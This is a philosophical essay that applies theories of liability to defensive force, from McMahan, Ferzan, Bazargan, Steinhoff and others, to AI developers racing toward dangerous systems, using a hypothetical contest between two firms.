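Blake Hereth (2023) holds in *Moral Excuse to the Pacifist's Rescue* that even the woman facing the driver who hates her may not kill him. On this view, it is always wrong to harm people physically without their consent, and a person who kills in self-defense has at most an excuse. Hereth acknowledges in *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism* that this is a minority position.

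Hereth starts from the conditions for duress, which are a grave and imminent threat and no reasonable alternative. Justified self-defense is usually thought to require the same things, so everyone who meets its conditions is also under duress. Since duress can excuse a hostage who is forced at gunpoint to kill an innocent person, it can excuse the self-defender too. That would explain why we don't blame her and why it seems unreasonable to expect her to let herself die. Hereth adds that it also makes sense of the remorse many people feel after killing, such as soldiers, or a Brooklyn jeweler who chased two robbers, shot at them and regretted it for the rest of his life.

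But a person can act rightly under duress, as a cashier does when she hands over the till to a gunman. So the fact that a self-defender could plead duress doesn't show that she needs to. The jeweler is a poor example because he was chasing men who were running away. Hereth concedes that an excuse can't explain the common belief that the victim acts permissibly, but replies that much of this belief's appeal comes from our reluctance to blame her.

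Hereth's view concerns physical harm. If it is correct, it would forbid shooting a racer, but it wouldn't by itself forbid fining him or revoking his company's license.

### Why a racer is an easier case

Otsuka and McMahan's objection is strongest when applied to people who have no choice about the danger they pose. The comparison with a boulder fails for the shopkeeper because he chooses to pick up the knife and walk across the street, and he could put it down, though the consequences would be terrible.

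Thomson's critics largely agree that someone who kills an innocent person under duress acts wrongly. McMahan describes a villain who orders a captive, at gunpoint, to kill an unconscious stranger, and says that the captive does wrong if he obeys, though he may not be blameworthy. Frowe, whom Hereth quotes, says much the same of a hostage in a similar case, and thinks we expect the hostage to accept even death rather than kill an innocent person. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, counts people who knowingly do wrongful harm under duress as minimally responsible threateners, which the falling man is not.

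Otsuka never meant his objection to protect people who are responsible for the threats they pose. In 1994 McMahan applied his own objection to blameless attackers in general, including any whom duress fully excused, though he doubted that duress could fully excuse a killing. By 2018 he had given up this broader claim for reasons related to responsibility.

The people who run firm A are even less like the falling man than the shopkeeper is. They read the risk estimates, meet and approve the next training run, and they could cancel it at the following meeting. If they stopped, they would lose their company, whereas the shopkeeper would lose his son. A reader who thinks the sunbather must leave her awning where it is can still accept Thomson's argument as applied to the firm's leaders.

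## McMahan on whether duress removes liability

In 1994, the best account of self-defense Jeff McMahan could find covered only culpable attackers. He argued that when someone's culpable action has made it inevitable that somebody will suffer, justice permits us to ensure that the culpable person suffers rather than an innocent one. He imagined two miners trapped underground with too little air for both. One of them deliberately caused the cave-in to kill the other, and has a small oxygen tank for himself. The innocent miner, he argued, may take the tank even though the other will then suffocate.

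Most people think they may kill a blameless attacker, but McMahan admitted that he had no fully convincing explanation of why. By 2005 he held that liability depends on responsibility for a threat rather than blame for it, which would explain why many such attackers may be killed. If that is right, duress doesn't by itself protect anyone from defensive force, because it usually excuses people from blame.

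### Coerced attackers in the 1994 paper

McMahan sorted blameless attackers by their excuses. Some endanger people by accident, some make a reasonable mistake, and some are insane or under hypnosis. A *compelled* attacker does wrong under coercion he can't resist, and an AI developer who pleads duress would belong in this group. But McMahan doubted that the group has any members. Someone who kills a bystander to save his own life is surely under extreme duress, he wrote, but it is hard to believe that this excuses the killing completely. The duress may only reduce his guilt.

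If so, the coerced killer is still partly to blame, so he is liable even on a theory that requires blame. Firm A's directors have a weaker excuse than he does, because they stand to lose only their company.

Soldiers made the problem harder, because governments deceive, indoctrinate and threaten many of the people who fight in their unjust wars, and most people can't resist that much pressure. If these soldiers are closer to innocent attackers than to murderers, and killing innocent attackers is wrong, though excusable, then a country that defends itself against them also acts wrongly. McMahan saw that this amounts to a form of pacifism, which few people would accept.

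### The conscientious driver

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, holds that a person can be liable to be killed without having done anything culpable. In his example, a man who keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully loses control of it through freak circumstances. The car heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up with him inside. McMahan considers the driver liable because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people.

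The pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, but only the driver's activity imposes serious risks on others. McMahan concedes that this difference is slight. But one of them must bear the whole harm, and he thinks it fairer that the driver should. If they could share the harm, for instance by each suffering a minor injury, the pedestrian might have to accept her part.

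McMahan generalizes from this case to what he calls the Responsibility Account. On this account, a person is liable to defensive force if he is morally responsible, through action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm. Harm is unjust if the victim is not liable to it and hasn't consented to it. Objective justification depends on the facts, not on what the person believes, so even reasonable driving lacks it if the car is going to hit someone.

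Otsuka had reached a similar view in 1994. In his example, a foreign dignitary is about to shake your hand when a third party projects a hologram of a pistol onto your hand. She has survived threats on her life before, and she draws a gun to shoot you. Nobody can blame her, but she is sane, in control of herself and aware of what a gun does, so Otsuka thinks you may kill her to save yourself.

McMahan also thinks that people can cause harm through voluntary action without being at all responsible for it, though he admits that he once mistakenly assumed otherwise. Suppose that a villain has tied you to a bomb and rigged a stranger's cell phone to set it off. When the stranger presses "send", he acts freely, but he has no way of foreseeing what will happen, and using a phone isn't a risky activity. McMahan thinks that the stranger is no more liable than a man falling off a cliff.

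McMahan developed these ideas in his book *Killing in War* (2009). Its contents list, which the bookseller TextbookRush reproduces, has separate headings for culpable threats and partially excused threats, and a joint heading for excused and innocent threats. McMahan uses "innocent" for people like the driver, who are responsible but not to blame, whereas in the table an *innocent threat* is someone who isn't responsible at all.

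| Kind of threatener | Example | Liable on McMahan's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpable | A murderer | Yes, to the most harm |
| Partly excused | A soldier who gives in to pressure to fight in an unjust war | Yes, to less |
| Responsible but not to blame | The conscientious driver | Yes, to less still |
| Innocent threat | The falling man, the phone user | No |
| Justified | A pilot whose raid on a vital target will also kill a few civilians | No |

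Firm A's directors meet both conditions of responsibility, since they decide what the firm does and can foresee the danger. They might object that the immediate cause of any catastrophe will be an AI system or someone misusing it, not them. McMahan has an example that answers this. A government official invents bad legal arguments for torturing suspects, and an innocent suspect is about to be tortured as a result. McMahan thinks she wouldn't wrong the official by inflicting a proportionate harm on him if that were the only way to prevent the torture, even though someone else would carry it out. By contrast, a murderer's mother isn't liable for having given birth to him. Training and deploying a dangerous system seems much closer to the official's contribution than to the mother's.

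The 2005 paper is harder to apply to a danger that may never materialize, because in it McMahan says that merely imposing a risk doesn't make a person liable if he causes no actual threat. Six years later, he held that the many soldiers who go through an unjust war without hurting anyone are still liable, because by going armed into a war zone they significantly raise the risk that innocent people will die. His later view fits firm A much better, since nobody knows yet whether its systems will kill anyone.

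### What duress changes

In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, McMahan (2011) says that how much harm a person is liable to depends mainly on the expected harm to innocent people, his causal contribution to it, whether he could foresee it, whether he acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently, any excuses he has, whether others are more responsible, and how much good harming him would do. Excuses affect the *degree* of his responsibility. McMahan says that in *Killing in War* he tried to reduce the excuses people usually offer for soldiers to "mere mitigating conditions". He argues that even if many of these soldiers had a full excuse, they would still be liable, because liability doesn't require culpability.

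On McMahan's mature view, duress reduces responsibility but normally doesn't remove it. His 2005 examples are accidents and mistakes, but the reasoning applies even more clearly to duress. The shopkeeper who stabs his neighbor because a gang is threatening his son knows what he is doing to her, while the driver has no idea that this trip will end badly.

People who object that the driver acts voluntarily while the shopkeeper has no real choice usually mean that we can't expect the shopkeeper to choose differently, not that he has lost control of his arm. George Fletcher, whom McMahan quotes, says that calling such an act involuntary is a way of "making the moral claim" that the person is not to be blamed. If that is what "involuntary" means, the objection just repeats that the shopkeeper has an excuse. Pressure strong enough to remove control altogether would put a person in the same position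 as the hypnotized attacker, but nobody has suggested that AI executives are under that kind of pressure.

A strong excuse changes how much harm the defender may do. McMahan (2009) suggests you might have to accept a broken finger if the alternative is to break both arms of a morally innocent attacker. In the 2011 paper he imagines someone who bears minimal responsibility for a threat to paralyze you. You may paralyze him if that is the only way to stop him. But if you could stop him and leave him the use of his arms by giving up a finger, you must do so, which you wouldn't owe a culpable attacker. When the harm can't be shared, McMahan thinks you may owe the minimally responsible person partial compensation afterward. This departs from the usual view that people who are liable to a harm have no claim to compensation for it. On these grounds, a racer with a good excuse might ask the public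 to bear part of the burden of shutting him down, even though he couldn't ask to stay open.

Firm A might also say that B is more responsible than it is. On McMahan's account, a person who bears some responsibility for an indivisible harm may escape liability if someone else bears more. But by staying in the race, A adds two percentage points to everyone's risk, and that added risk disappears if A alone stops. It would fall on members of the public, almost none of whom are anywhere near as responsible for the danger as A's directors.

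### Ferzan's requirement of culpability

Kimberly Ferzan, a theorist of criminal law, thinks that only culpable people are liable to defensive force. McMahan (2005) sets out her view and replies to it in *Self-Defense and Culpability*. On Ferzan's account, a right of self-defense begins only when the attacker is actually culpable, and the defender's reasonable belief that the attacker is culpable isn't enough. But once the attacker is culpable, the defender may rely on his own beliefs about how much force he needs.

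In Ferzan's example, a woman playing Russian roulette loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a man's head and begins to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. Ferzan thinks he was justified because she culpably forced him to guess. This view is attractive when applied to AI, where people may have to act before they know whether the danger is real. If a firm's directors are culpable, they should bear the harm of a wrong guess. But if the directors have a complete excuse, Ferzan's view gives the public no right of self-defense against them.

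McMahan answers with a variation in which a villain has tricked the woman into believing that she is taking part in a psychology experiment, that the bullet is a blank and that the man is only pretending to be terrified. Ferzan must say that the man is justified in killing the first woman but not the second. But he can't tell them apart, so he couldn't know in advance what the law allows him to do. The public would face the same difficulty with AI companies. Outsiders can see what a company builds, but they can't easily see how much pressure its directors were under or how hard they tried to resist it.

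McMahan's other main objection is that it is unclear what an attacker has to be culpable for. Imagine a woman is firing at you in an alley, not knowing that you have filled her gun with blanks. A second gunman appears at a basement window, and you can block his shot only by killing the woman so that she falls in front of it. She is culpable and you need to kill her to survive, but she is no danger to you. If her culpability is enough, it is hard to say why you couldn't do the same to someone who tried to shoot you yesterday, or who tried to shoot somebody else a year ago. The objection is not decisive. McMahan himself is inclined to think that you may kill her, and says he doesn't know where to draw the line.

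Neither argument proves that a fully excused attacker is liable. That claim depends mainly on the case of the conscientious driver, and McMahan says most of us have only weak or doubtful intuitions about it. Ferzan and David Rodin think it unfair to hold the driver liable when he has met every reasonable moral demand.

Bazargan replies that we already make blameless people bear costs. For example, a hiker who is bleeding badly may break into an empty cabin to use the owner's bandages. He does the right thing, but he must pay for the window and the supplies. Bazargan argues that if acting rightly doesn't exempt the hiker from paying, being blameless can't exempt everyone from defensive harm. Ferzan can answer that paying a bill is very different from being shot. In response, Bazargan imagines that he negligently injures both himself and a stranger, and that a court makes him pay for the stranger's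 surgery, which leaves him unable to afford his own. This example shows that a duty to compensate can harm someone's health. But negligence is a kind of fault, and Bazargan's earlier work classes it as culpable, so the example doesn't show that a *blameless* person can be liable to bodily harm.

The argument from compensation therefore supports fining a company or suspending its license more strongly than it supports violence, because these measures are much more like billing the hiker than shooting him. Someone who agrees with Ferzan about violence could still accept that an excused racer is liable to financial losses.

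Ferzan's requirement protects a racer from liability only if duress fully excuses him. If McMahan's early doubt was right and duress rarely or never fully excuses killing an innocent person, then most racers who know what they are doing are culpable to some degree, and would be liable on Ferzan's theory too.

### Bazargan's two-part account

Bazargan agrees with McMahan that responsibility is enough for liability, but he thinks it draconian to say that a careful driver has lost her right to life. He therefore offers a two-part account in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (2014).

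The first part limits liability by multiplying the harm a person threatens by her share of responsibility for it. A fully culpable person is 100% responsible, and a minimally responsible threatener might be between 5% and 10% responsible. Bazargan uses these figures only as illustrations and doesn't claim that anyone could measure responsibility so exactly. A driver who is 5% responsible for a threat to kill someone is liable to no more harm than a fully culpable person who threatens a harm one-twentieth as bad, such as a broken wrist. We may not kill a person to stop her from breaking someone's wrist, so the driver is liable to some harm but not to death.

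The second part is that the pedestrian may kill her anyway, because killing her is the lesser evil. It is worse for someone with no responsibility to die than for someone with a little. Bazargan recognizes that ordinary lesser-evil reasoning can hardly justify this. Suppose that the driver and the pedestrian each have 60 years to live, and that the driver's liability covers half the harm of killing her. The lesser-evil justification must then cover the other half, a loss of 30 years. If such a justification requires preventing ten times as much harm as is inflicted, killing her would have to save 300 years of life, but it saves only 60. Bazargan solves this by discounting the harm to the driver, because her choice created the situation in which one of them must die.

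With these numbers, however, the 30 years would have to count as 6 or fewer, which is a large discount for someone who is only 5% responsible. Helen Frowe's attempt to justify killing the falling man by combining a duty with a lesser-evil justification had much the same problem.

The difficulty matters less for firm A, because Bazargan's limit rises with the number of victims. In another of his examples, a woman transports volatile materials and takes every reasonable precaution, but an explosion now threatens to kill 20 people. If she is 5% responsible, that is equivalent to full responsibility for one death, so she is liable to be killed, and killing her needs no lesser-evil justification. A's decision to keep racing adds 160 million expected deaths, and 5% of that is 8 million. If expected deaths count in the same way as certain ones, the limit on its directors' liability would be far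 above any harm the public would need to inflict, even if the directors had a very strong excuse. But this is only an upper limit. Bazargan says that someone who can be stopped with a painful pinch is liable to no more than the pinch.

Jonathan Quong has a counterexample that involves duress. Carl will break Albert's legs unless Albert cuts off Betty's. Suppose a fully culpable attacker would be liable to be killed in defense of Betty's legs. If duress makes Albert less liable than that, it seems Betty may not kill him, even to save her legs. Bazargan replies that some fates are worse than death. Perhaps a fully culpable attacker would be liable to be tortured and then killed, in which case Albert could be less liable and still be liable to be killed. The reply is consistent, but it requires us to accept torture as a possible form of defense. It seems simpler to say that Albert's excuse is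 weak because he is inflicting a worse injury than the one he is trying to avoid. Firm A is doing the same on a much larger scale.

### Tadros on duties

Victor Tadros uses a broader idea of liability in "Duty and Liability" (2012). As Bazargan explains it, Tadros thinks that a person is liable to a harm if he hasn't consented to it but imposing it wouldn't wrong him. He can be liable without having done anything to lose a right. If a tornado throws an unconscious man at a woman, he can be liable to some harm, because if he were awake and able to steer, he would have a duty to avoid hitting her at some cost to himself.

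A duty that someone *would* have if he were awake is a questionable basis for harming him, for the reasons McMahan gave against Frowe. The case of firm A doesn't depend on such a duty, because its directors are awake and able to stop. On this approach, their liability depends on how much they must give up to avoid adding to everyone's risk of death. That very plausibly includes their company. The pressure on them may excuse them from blame for failing in that duty, but an excuse doesn't cancel the duty. If others may enforce it, they may impose at least the losses that the directors should have accepted voluntarily.

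### The verdicts on firm A

The table covers the first version of the two-firm example, in which A increases the danger by staying in the race. In the variant where A would make things worse by leaving, A can claim to be justified, and McMahan thinks a justification does remove liability.

| Theory | If duress excuses A completely | If duress excuses A partly | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan in 1994 | Perhaps not liable | Liable, to a degree that depends on its blame | Blame was the only basis for liability that fully convinced him |
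| McMahan from 2005 | Liable, to less than a culpable firm | Liable, to more than if fully excused | A is responsible for an unjust threat that it can foresee |
| Ferzan | Not liable | Liable | Only culpable people are liable to defensive force |
| Bazargan | Liable, up to a small percentage of an enormous harm | Liable, up to a larger percentage | Liability is the harm threatened multiplied by responsibility |
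| Tadros | Liable, at least to the losses A has a duty to accept | The same, and perhaps to more | Others may enforce A's duty not to endanger people |

In the columns for a complete excuse, only Ferzan firmly denies that A is liable. Even on her theory, the public could appeal to a lesser-evil justification.

If A's directors know that they are adding to everyone's danger, they can't compare themselves to the phone user or even to the driver, who reasonably expects to get home without hurting anybody. Duress is then their only excuse. On McMahan's account, this knowledge makes them liable to more harm. Bazargan classes people who knowingly do wrong as culpable unless something like coercion explains their choice, so on his account too, much depends on how strong the pressure was.

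A may also have said publicly that its work could be catastrophic. This doesn't make the work more dangerous, but it may affect who should bear the harm if the public turns out to be mistaken. McMahan describes a practical joker who convincingly pretends to be about to commit murder. If the victim shoots at him in apparent self-defense, McMahan thinks the victim doesn't become liable to be killed in turn, because the joker is responsible for the mistake. He says the same of a harmless soldier who goes armed and in uniform into a war zone on the unjust side. If A announces that its systems might kill everyone and keeps building them, its directors are partly responsible for the public's belief that the systems are dangerous. The directors would then be in a poor position to complain if a regulator shut the firm down and the systems later proved harmless.

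But the joker wants to deceive people, while an honest risk estimate helps them. If publishing one made a firm more liable, every firm would be safest saying nothing. It seems better to treat A's statements mainly as evidence that it knew of the danger. A firm that knew and kept quiet would be at least as liable.

Finally, A's directors may sincerely think that there is no risk. Their excuse is then ignorance, and they can hardly plead duress, because nobody can be pressured into taking a risk that he doesn't think exists. Lang (2011), in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, defends an excuse of this kind for conscientious soldiers. He imagines a man called Yellow, who works for an organization that recovers stolen goods. Yellow knows that it sometimes sends him, by mistake or corruptly, on what is really a robbery, and he refuses to go whenever he realizes this. When he goes without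 realizing it, Lang thinks that he may have an excuse. A director who honestly thinks his product safe, but would stop if he thought it dangerous, resembles Yellow.

McMahan replies that even if Lang is right, the soldiers remain liable and the excuse affects only how much harm is proportionate. He also doubts that many soldiers are so scrupulous. He thinks people who go to war must make "a strenuous effort" to find out whether their cause is just, because they know they may kill. AI executives have more time to investigate than conscripts do and much better access to the evidence. If they investigate thoroughly and reasonably conclude there is no serious danger, they are like the conscientious driver. McMahan and Bazargan would then hold them liable to a small degree, and Ferzan would not hold them liable at all.

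The directors would find it much harder to claim that they are like the phone user, who couldn't have foreseen any danger. Senior people in their own industry have been warning about the danger in public. And if the directors avoided looking into it because they might have found that they were obliged to stop, their ignorance is itself a fault, and they may be liable even on Ferzan's theory.

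## Resisting a developer who is justified and not merely excused

Firm A's directors might say they need no excuse because they have done nothing wrong. On their view, the world is safer with them in the race than it would be if they left it to a worse rival. Anthropic's policy and Amodei's essays contain versions of this claim. If it is true, A has a lesser-evil justification, and showing that people may resist an excused threatener doesn't show that they may resist A. Philosophers disagree about whether people may resist someone who is justified in endangering them, and much of the debate uses the example of a bomber crew.

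### Five bombers and five villagers

McMahan, in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, imagines a bomber crew of five fighting in a just war of humanitarian intervention. If they bomb a certain military target, they will save 100 innocent civilians whom enemy soldiers would otherwise kill, and nothing else can save any of them. But the target is on the border with a neutral country, and the explosion will throw debris onto a tiny village on the other side, killing all five residents. The villagers know all this, and they have an anti-aircraft weapon.

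The mission would save twenty people for each person it kills. In the trolley case the ratio is only five to one, and most people think the bystander may divert the trolley. Creating a new danger, as the bombers do, may be harder to justify than redirecting an existing one, as the bystander does. McMahan doubts that this difference outweighs the better ratio, so he considers the bombing justified. The villagers keep their right not to be killed, and the bombers *infringe* it, which is his term for permissibly overriding a right.

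Most people McMahan has discussed the case with think the villagers may shoot the plane down. Real wars provide some support for this view. The Soviet Union invaded Finland for territory it wanted in order to defend Leningrad, and the later siege, in which more than a million civilians died, suggests its fears were well founded. Yet nearly everyone outside the Soviet Union thought the Finns were right to fight. McMahan defended the villagers in 2005. He now thinks the balance of reasons is against them, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument.

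### Why McMahan changed his mind

The villagers can't justify shooting as the lesser evil, because they would kill as many people as they saved and leave the 100 to die. So either the bombers must be liable, or the villagers must have a personal permission to put their own lives first.

McMahan argues that the bombers are not liable. A liable person has no right to fight back, so if the bombers were liable, the villagers could shoot at them but they could not defend themselves. He finds this hard to believe when the only difference between the two groups is that the bombers attacked first, which they were justified in doing. Liability would also seem to let other people kill the crew, including neutral strangers and the enemy soldiers whose crimes made the bombing necessary.

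One objection is that justification doesn't seem to remove every kind of liability. A passer-by who breaks into a house for insulin to save a diabetic's life is justified, but the law makes her compensate the owner, much like Bazargan's hiker in the cabin. McMahan replies that making the passer-by pay doesn't let anyone stop her, whereas making her liable to defensive force would. He also thinks that the diabetic, who benefited, should pay instead.

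He argues that a personal permission would allow too much killing. Most people think it is harder to justify killing someone intentionally than as a side effect. So if the villagers may intentionally kill five bombers who aren't liable, they should also be allowed to save themselves in a way that kills six bystanders as a side effect, which few people would accept.

McMahan's conclusion applies only to killing. Suppose the villagers could jam the plane's bomb doors by remote control. He thinks they may do so, even though the 100 civilians would then die, because preventing a rescue is not as bad as killing. Similarly, you may kill a murderer who is attacking you even if he is a surgeon who would have saved two patients tomorrow, but you may not throw a grenade at him if it would also kill two bystanders. A neutral outsider may not jam the doors, since he has no special reason to prefer the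 five to the 100. If enough lives depended on the mission, even the villagers would have to let it go ahead.

### The case for liability

Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, thinks it matters a great deal who attacked first. The villagers infringe nobody's rights by living in their village, but the bombers, however good their reasons, are about to infringe the villagers' rights. Steinhoff also accuses McMahan of inconsistency. On McMahan's theory, people forfeit rights through their own responsible actions. The villagers still have a right to life because they have done nothing, so Steinhoff asks how they could have lost the right to defend it.

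Steinhoff then adds 500 other villagers, each with an anti-aircraft gun, who will try to protect the five. The bombers can reach the target only by killing all 500. If the 500 have no justification for shooting, McMahan's theory seems to make them liable to be killed, and the bombers may kill 500 people who were threatening nobody to save 100. Steinhoff finds this unacceptable. McMahan could reply that the 500 have a good excuse, which reduces the harm to which they are liable. But McMahan thinks that even the conscientious driver is liable to be killed, so an excuse seems unlikely to protect the 500.

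Steinhoff answers the worry about strangers and enemy soldiers by arguing that a person's liability to attack doesn't alone justify attacking them. He notes that an old oak has no right to be left standing, but that this doesn't justify cutting it down. The villagers have a reason to shoot at the bombers, and their families and compatriots may have one too, but a neutral stranger doesn't. Sometimes even the victim should hold back. If a dictator's son is about to slap you, and his father will kill 100 people if you defend yourself, you should take the slap, even though defending yourself wouldn't wrong the son. Steinhoff also allows the bombers to shoot back because their mission is important.

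Adam Hosein takes a position between the two, which Kimberly Ferzan describes in a review for the online journal Jotwell. He thinks that the bombers are liable, but that the villagers may not stop the mission, because of the good it will do. Once the bomb had dropped, though, they would be permitted to use a shield that threw the debris back at the plane, even though the plane would crash. His principle is that people should bear the burdens of their own good deeds rather than pass them on to others. McMahan is unsure what to say about a similar case.

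Jonathan Quong and Helen Frowe discuss a trolley case in which the workman on the side-track can save himself by throwing a grenade at the person about to divert the trolley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong thinks the workman may do this, at least when it doesn't prevent the rescue of the five. Frowe thinks he may not interfere, even harmlessly. She argues that people are usually *required* to prevent the greater harm, and that morality can't both require one person to turn the trolley and permit another to stop her. The table shows how their views apply to the bombers.

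| Philosopher | Are the bombers liable? | May the villagers shoot them down? |
|---|---|---|
| McMahan in 2005 | No | Yes, and the bombers may shoot back |
| McMahan now | No | No, but they may jam the bomb doors |
| Quong | No | Yes, at least if the 100 are saved anyway |
| Frowe | No | No, and they may not jam the doors either |
| Hosein | Yes | No, but they may turn the debris back on the crew |
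| Steinhoff | Yes | Yes |

So a racer can't claim that everyone must leave him alone just because he is justified. Four of the six positions in the table allow the villagers to kill the bombers in at least some circumstances, and two of those, McMahan's earlier view and Steinhoff's, allow it even if it prevents the rescue. Some criminal lawyers, however, hold that two justified people can never be in conflict.

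### Is firm A like the bombers?

In the variant of the two-firm example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 12% if A alone stops, so A can claim to be protecting everyone by continuing.

If this is true, the public differs from the villagers, who would survive if they shot down the plane. People who shut down only A would add two percentage points to their own chance of dying, which is not self-defense on any theory. Even if Steinhoff is right that justified people can be liable, the public would have no defensive reason to act on A's liability. The dispute about the bombers would matter more if A endangered some people more than B did, such as the citizens of a country against which A's government might use its systems. But a catastrophe that kills everyone doesn't spare one group at the expense of another.

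A prevents only one and a half times as much danger as it creates (6 points against 4), far below the bombers' ratio of twenty to one. But everyone shares both the danger and the protection, so A's staying in the race might be justified by a principle of Derek Parfit's that McMahan mentions. On this principle, an act is wrong if it treats people in a way they wouldn't have sufficient reason to consent to. Everyone has good reason to consent to A's staying in the race, because it lowers the danger from 12% to 10%.

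But in the example, the risk is 2% if both firms stop, and hardly anyone would have a reason to consent to 10% if they could have 2%.

### Which alternatives are open?

The bombers are justified only because there is no other way to save the civilians, a condition McMahan builds into his account of lesser-evil justification. Ferzan gives a more familiar example in Jotwell, in which you drive a sick friend to the hospital at breakneck speed. This may do more good than harm, but you could have called 911 and put fewer pedestrians at risk. She asks whether you must choose the least evil or only *a* lesser one, and she suspects that the more harmful act isn't justified when a less harmful alternative is available.

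A's decision to carry on saves 160 million expected lives compared with stopping alone, but loses 640 million compared with a joint stop, which would lower the risk by eight percentage points. A will say that only the first comparison is fair because it can't make B stop, but A has options besides racing and quitting.

A could offer to stop if B does. Suppose B accepts with probability *p*, and otherwise both firms carry on as before. The chance of catastrophe, in percent, is then 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 8*p*, which is below 10 whenever B has any chance of accepting. So if making the offer doesn't weaken A's position, A can't justify racing without making it.

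A could also stop first and hope that B follows. If B follows with probability *q*, and A stays out of the race either way, the percentage chance of catastrophe is 2*q* + 12(1 − *q*), or 12 − 10*q*. This is below 10% if *q* is more than one in five. When A refuses to go first, it is therefore assuming that B is unlikely to follow. That assumption may be right, but A should have to defend it. If A could rejoin the race when B did not follow, stopping first would be worth trying even at a lower *q*.

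Real developers have given mixed evidence on how achievable a joint stop is. Amodei said at Davos that an enforceable agreement would be hard to get, which is a reason to think *p* is small. But he and senior people at other companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so they presumably don't think *p* is zero.

A's justification would be weaker if A had helped to remove the better option. McMahan allows that a justified person may still be liable if his own earlier wrongdoing created the situation that now justifies him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in ordinary self-defense, where a victim destroys his Taser and can then stop his attacker only by shooting him dead. The victim probably cannot claim that the killing was necessary. A firm that had lobbied against a joint stop would be in much the same position if it argued that none was available.

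Even if B will never agree to anything, A has to race as safely as it can. Suppose A could cut its own share of the danger from 4 points to 3 by giving up some profit, without falling behind B. The extra point of danger does nothing to restrain B, so A can't justify imposing it. On Hosein's principle, A should pay for the good it does, and forcing it to do so would preserve the benefit of having it in the race.

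The public may also have options that A lacks. If a government can stop both firms, A no longer has a careless rival to hold back. McMahan and Steinhoff disagree about a similar case. Some of the enemy soldiers have a change of heart and can make sure that the 100 civilians live, but they cannot tell the bombers. They can save the villagers by shooting down the plane, or they can let the mission go ahead. McMahan thinks they should not shoot. Steinhoff answers that the bombing is no longer necessary, so it is no longer justified. He seems right, since McMahan himself says that whether an act is justified in the sense that removes liability depends on the facts. A would have even less to complain about than the bombers, because a government can tell it that B is stopping too. A's argument against stopping alone therefore does not apply to rules that bind every rival.

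### B says the same about A

B's directors may be just as sure that A is the dangerous one, but A's directors and B's can't both be right. In the variant, B is more careless, so suppose the risk would fall to 6% if B alone stopped. B then adds four percentage points to everyone's chance of dying by staying in, and it acts wrongly even if its directors are sincere.

Both firms could be right about a slightly different claim, that their own departure would make things worse. Perhaps each monitors the other, and either would become reckless without a competitor. But developers who invoke a worse rival are usually claiming to be more careful than that rival, and two firms can't each be more careful than the other.

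With more than two firms, the claim becomes easier to make but proves less. If five firms are racing, four of them can truthfully say that a less careful firm is in the race. But the fourth most careful firm makes people safer by staying only if its place would otherwise go to the fifth.

An outsider who can't tell which of two firms is more careful learns little from their assurances, since both would give them. Stopping one at random isn't a good idea either. On these figures, it leaves an even chance of a 12% or a 6% risk, which averages 9%. That is barely better than doing nothing and much worse than stopping both, which leaves a 2% risk.

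### Falling back on an excuse

If A turns out to be wrong about B, or about the chance of a joint stop, its directors can still say they made a reasonable mistake. On McMahan's view, this excuses them but leaves them liable, like the conscientious driver, because they had no justification in fact. Bazargan likewise counts people who make reasonable mistakes about a risk as minimally responsible threateners, along with people who act under duress.

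The directors would have some trouble pleading both duress and a sincere belief that racing protected everyone. Pleading duress means saying that they knew racing was wrong and gave in to pressure, but if they held that belief, they would have thought it right to race even without pressure. The two excuses can still mix in practice, since being under pressure to do something may make it easier to believe that it is right.

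On McMahan's and Bazargan's accounts, the public may use some force against A under either excuse, and A's directors have no right to fight back. The public no longer has to settle the argument about the bombers before acting.

Quong's account is more favorable to the directors, because someone who believes he is choosing the lesser evil accepts that his victims have rights and thinks the stakes override them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by David Clark (2026), who finds it implausible that such a person escapes liability when he is wrong. Clark's objection is persuasive in A's case. If A has badly misjudged the danger from its rival, the public is no safer because A's directors took people's rights seriously when making the decision.

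## How much force is allowed when the risk is uncertain and shared

Whichever excuse firm A's directors plead, the public may use only necessary and proportionate force against them. Both limits are harder to apply to AI development than to a knife attack, because the catastrophe may never happen and thousands of people contribute to the danger.

### Sharing the cost with a blameless attacker

In *Self-Defense against Morally Innocent Threats*, McMahan describes a blameless attacker who is about to break your arm. You can stop him by breaking both his arms, or by breaking only one if you accept a broken finger. McMahan treats this choice as a matter of narrow proportionality. You wouldn't have to accept the broken finger to spare a fully culpable attacker's second arm, so the attacker's innocence reduces the force you may use.

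Sometimes the harm can't be shared because the defender must kill or be killed, but Ford argues that such cases are rare and that a defender can usually accept some harm or risk so that both people survive. In one example, a truck driver loses control and heads for a motorist whose car carries an anti-tank missile. The motorist could destroy the truck, or swerve off the road and wreck his own car against a tree. Ford thinks that how much a defender should accept depends on how culpable the other person is. If the other person is blameless, the two should share the harm and risk about equally. If the other person is partly culpable, the defender might have to accept a broken arm but not a permanent disability, and if fully culpable, the defender owes them almost nothing.

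If duress excuses A's directors completely, this proposal seems to require the public to split the burden equally with them. Sharing the risk would be terrible for the public. If the public let A keep one small project that added a hundredth of a percentage point to everyone's chance of dying, that would mean 800,000 expected deaths among the world's eight billion people. It would be much easier to share the financial cost. If shutting A down cost its owners $100 billion and the public paid half, each person would pay $6.25.

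So a developer with a good excuse for racing might reasonably ask for money, but not for permission to continue. Even the claim to money is doubtful, because paying firms to leave a race rewards them for having entered it. A developer with only a partial excuse would be entitled to less than half.

### When a milder method might fail

A defender must not use more force than she needs, but milder methods often work less well. The philosopher Seth Lazar imagines a victim who can either shoot her attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving her own life, or disarm him and break his rib, with a 0.5 chance. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Lazar rejects two simple rules for such cases. One requires the mildest method that has any chance of working, so she would have to try to disarm him even if her chance were only 0.1. The other lets her choose whatever protects her best, as long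 as it is proportionate. She could then kill him even if disarming him gave her a 0.85 chance, which Lazar thinks gives too little weight to the attacker's life.

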